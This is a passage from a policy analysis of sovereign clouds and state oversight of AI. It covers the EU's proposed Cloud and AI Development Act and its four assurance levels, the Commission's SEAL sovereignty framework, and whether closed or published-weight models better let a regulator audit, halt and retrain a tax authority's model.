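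An isolated cloud gives its owner almost complete control over halting an AI system, but the owner may be the agency that most needs supervision. Microsoft was able to disable services for Israel's Unit 8200 because the unit used Microsoft's ordinary cloud. If the unit had used an isolated one, Microsoft could have withheld updates but could not have switched anything off, and its business records might not have shown enough to prompt a review. A parliament that pays for an isolated cloud would have to replace the outside check that is lost, for instance by giving a regulator security-cleared inspectors and a legal right to enter the facility.

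Isolation is also useful for testing dangerous models, because it makes the weights harder to steal. Some developers might agree to deliver a model to an isolated site that they would refuse to send to an ordinary government office.

### The four levels in the EU's proposed law

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would make public bodies buy sovereign clouds. According to the explanation that accompanies the bill, three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The bill is also meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

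An annex defines four "Union assurance levels". The table gives the main differences as the European Commission sets them out there.

| Level | Can a foreign company control the operator? | Other main conditions | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The operator has an EU establishment and keeps its machines and customers' data in the EU | The operator itself |
| 2 | Yes, if it can show that its owners cannot disrupt the service or reach the data | All staff and technical support are in the EU | An independent auditor |
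| 3 | Only if it comes from a country the Commission has approved | Staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor |
| 4 | No | No foreign company controls how the software develops, and the cybersecurity certificate is of a higher grade | An independent auditor |

Level 1 would change little, since an American hyperscaler with a European subsidiary could probably declare that it complies. Level 2 is harder to judge. The operator must show that it has prevented foreign governments from accessing customers' data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft France told the French Senate about American court orders. Whether an American company could pass would depend on how much the auditor trusts encryption and confidential computing.

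Level 2 also covers cases like the one in which the ICC's prosecutor lost his email. The operator must show that its foreign owners cannot make it enforce another country's sanctions, unless those sanctions are also legitimate under EU or national law. If its service includes foreign software, the operator must block any remote feature that could disrupt the service, even during an update. It must also have the security-relevant parts of the source code audited and keep a plan for switching to an alternative.

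S3NS and Bleu might reach level 3 if auditors found that Google and Microsoft had no hidden control over them, but would probably fail level 4 because American companies design and maintain the underlying software.

The Commission could admit American companies to level 3 only if the United States met six conditions. Two of these are that it has no measures to compel an operator to degrade or interrupt a service, and none that would hold back state-of-the-art technology. After the June order and the export controls on chips, it is hard to see how the United States could qualify. But the Commission, assisted by a committee, would decide, and it might do so while Washington was threatening tariffs.

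### How much the bill would help a regulator

None of the criteria requires an operator to let anyone test an AI model. The closest rule, which applies at level 2 and above, bars anyone from using data from the service to train or fine-tune an AI system run by a foreign company or government. To check this, the auditor should look at documents that list each model's version and training sources. An AI regulator would want to see those documents too, but the auditor's job is to assess the operator for certification, and it must keep what it learns confidential.

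The bill would give national authorities new inspection powers to demand information, search premises, copy records and question staff. These powers would be for enforcing the sovereignty rules, so authorities could not use them to find out why a model rejects certain taxpayers.

The country where the operator has its main establishment would have exclusive authority to enforce the rules. If the Italian government suspected that its cloud operator, based in Ireland, had let foreign staff into the system, it would have to ask the Irish authority to look into it, even if the data centre were in Milan. The Irish authority would have two months to answer, or longer if it asked for more information. The bill would thus replace some of Italy's dependence on the United States with dependence on another member state, which is much less worrying but still leaves another government in charge of the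 inspection.

Every two years, public bodies would have to assess which of their activities matter for public order, in areas such as energy, health, justice and defence, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. Everything else would need level 1. They could make exceptions if no suitable service existed, if an earlier tender had attracted no suitable offers, or if the cost was disproportionate. Private banks and hospitals would not have to make these assessments at first, although the Commission could later require them in highly critical sectors.

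The bill is not yet law. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reports that the European Parliament presented a report on it in November, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve it. If it came into force in mid-2027, governments would have until mid-2028 to finish their first assessments and then up to 12 months to move to another cloud. A tax authority might therefore stay on its current cloud until 2029.

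### What the Commission asked its own suppliers

The Commission already uses a different system, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, to buy cloud services for EU institutions. It is a set of purchasing criteria, so it binds only companies that want the contract. The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that the Commission awarded four providers a €180 million contract in April 2026.

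The framework rates a provider on eight objectives, including its ownership, legal exposure, supply chain and security. Each objective gets a level from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full sovereignty). The provider's overall level is its lowest result, so a single SEAL-1 would give it SEAL-1 overall even if the other seven results were SEAL-4. The Commission set SEAL-2 as the minimum and used a separate weighted score to compare the bidders that reached it.

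The framework's levels sound like the bill's but measure different things. The bill leaves out hardware, so a European operator whose cloud runs on Nvidia accelerators could reach the top level, level 4. The framework includes chips, and the European Commission concedes that SEAL-4, the framework's top level, is unrealistic for now because Europe depends on foreign hardware.

For an auditor, the framework is the more useful of the two. Its questions cover whether the customer can see who accessed its data, when and where, and whether it can audit the use of AI models. At SEAL-2, the provider must make logs available and allow audits of its critical suppliers. At SEAL-4, the logs must be impossible to alter. The logs could show that someone at the tax authority sent the model 40,000 returns on a certain night, but not why the model gave the scores it did.

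These rights belong to the buyer, so a regulator would benefit only if the contract or a law extended them to it. A mid-sized state could still reuse most of the Commission's 43 questions and add some about AI, such as whether its regulator may query the model and how long each version stays available. It would need staff to check the answers. The Commission found that relying on bidders' self-declarations took a lot of work.

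### What national programmes have bought

National compute programmes have so far bought mostly American technology and used local operators to run it. By June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported what it calls AI factories in 25 countries, including Armenia, Ecuador and Vietnam, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. These are complete data centres built to Nvidia's design, often run by a domestic telecoms company. Such sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Domestic buyers still need American permission, and US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

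OpenAI also sells access to its models under the label "sovereign". Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 projects in its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, about half of them connected with Stargate, its data-centre project. Iceland obtained access in exchange for high-quality Icelandic-language data. Even when the data centres are in the partner country, the partner cannot inspect or modify the models they run. OpenAI can also shelve a project, as it did with Stargate UK.

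Other governments have paid for models. India's IT ministry chose Sarvam AI to build the country's first home-grown foundation model, and Nigeria worked with Awarri on an open-source model for African languages. South Korea selected five research teams and gave them money, compute and data-centre support.

The hardware in a national data centre adds little to oversight, because a regulator might need only two servers for its tests, or 0.16% of a centre with 10,000 accelerators. The people may matter more. Korean engineers who have trained a large model know where data goes wrong, how a test can mislead and what a developer could reasonably be expected to document. The EU's AI Office was short of this expertise in the dispute over Mythos. A government would have to hire some of these engineers as examiners, at salaries that compete with those at the companies it had funded. It is too early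 to tell whether any government has done so on a large scale.

Courts can also send police to a local data centre, although a raid on a Stargate site would achieve little if OpenAI kept copies of the model abroad.

### Local chips or local weights

The example state might have the budget for only one of two changes. It could have a domestic company run the tax authority's closed American model on domestic chips, or it could keep the American chips and cloud operator but switch the authority to a model with published weights.

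| Power | Closed model on domestic machines | Published weights on American machines |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The regulator can send queries if the developer agrees | The regulator can copy the weights, examine them and test them in private |
| Halt | The authority can stop using the model, but the developer can also withdraw it | The authority can stop, and nobody can withdraw the weights |
| Set and enforce rules | Only the developer can change the model | The authority can retrain the model to comply |

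The second option is better on every row. It is also far cheaper, because nobody has to build a chip industry. The American operator could still suspend the authority's account, but the authority could keep a copy of the weights on a disk and start again with another operator.

Suppose the regulator finds that the model flags people in poor districts twice as often as their returns justify. With the closed model, the regulator would have to persuade the developer to investigate a problem that affects one customer in a small country. With published weights, the authority's staff or a contractor could retrain the model on corrected cases and run the ten thousand old returns through it again. Retraining might not fix the problem, but the regulator would know that the authority had tried.

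Published weights have drawbacks for oversight too. They do not show what data the model was trained on, so a state that wants to check this needs a fully open-source model, whose developer also releases the training data and code. Each time an agency retrains its copy, the regulator has a new version to test, so ten agencies could easily create ten audits. A developer can correct a closed model for every customer at once, but it cannot do this for copies of published weights that others have downloaded, or recall those copies if the model proves dangerous.

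The state would still depend on foreigners for new models. Meinhardt and colleagues note that most efforts to adapt AI to local languages start from American open-weight models, and that running such models at scale usually requires foreign hardware and cloud services too. If American developers stopped publishing weights, the tax authority could keep using its existing model, but that model would slowly fall behind. This may not matter much for years when scoring tax returns, but it would matter sooner to a government that wanted the strongest model for defending its networks.

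### What the extra control costs

Sovereign versions of a cloud are more expensive and more complicated to run than the ordinary kind. If the Commission's four providers charged the 25% to 40% premium that France's audit office estimated for SecNumCloud certification, it would account for between €36 million and €51 million of the €180 million contract:

180 − (180 ÷ 1.25) = 36

180 − (180 ÷ 1.40) ≈ 51

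The same money could pay for testers. Increasing the AI Office's staff who supervise advanced models from 40 to 160 would cost about €18 million a year, assuming €150,000 for each additional person. Even the lower estimate of the premium would cover two years of the larger staff. The two purchases serve different purposes, but a government that mainly wants to know what its AI systems do would get more from the testers.

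Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign products from the big American companies often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on those companies. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's designs would have to rewrite a lot of code even to switch to AMD. They recommend that governments build capacity at home where it is critical, use foreign suppliers where that is efficient, and aim for more choice instead of independence. Whyman's paper for CSIS reaches a similar conclusion about strict ownership rules. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one member of Meinhardt's team advises Google. Advice to accept some dependence suits these companies, although the survey is rather critical of their products.

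Advocates of European clouds also have commercial interests. Eurosmart's *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026) asks the EU to make organisations in highly critical sectors use level 3 or 4 clouds. Eurosmart represents digital-security companies, which would presumably win some of the business. The European Parliament briefing notes that the opponents who call the bill discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. Many of them would lose business if it passed.

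The Commission defends the bill on grounds of confidentiality and continuity. It argues that decisions in other countries could interrupt services on which public order depends, a reasonable fear given the June order and the suspension of Nayara's email. Members of the European Parliament add that the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), but neither their argument nor the Commission's is about auditing AI.

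Portulans Institute makes a better argument from oversight in its case for pooled compute, which is that a government can risk enforcing its rules if it has a fallback. But a sovereign cloud would give the tax authority a fallback only if the cloud also held a model that the developer could not withdraw.
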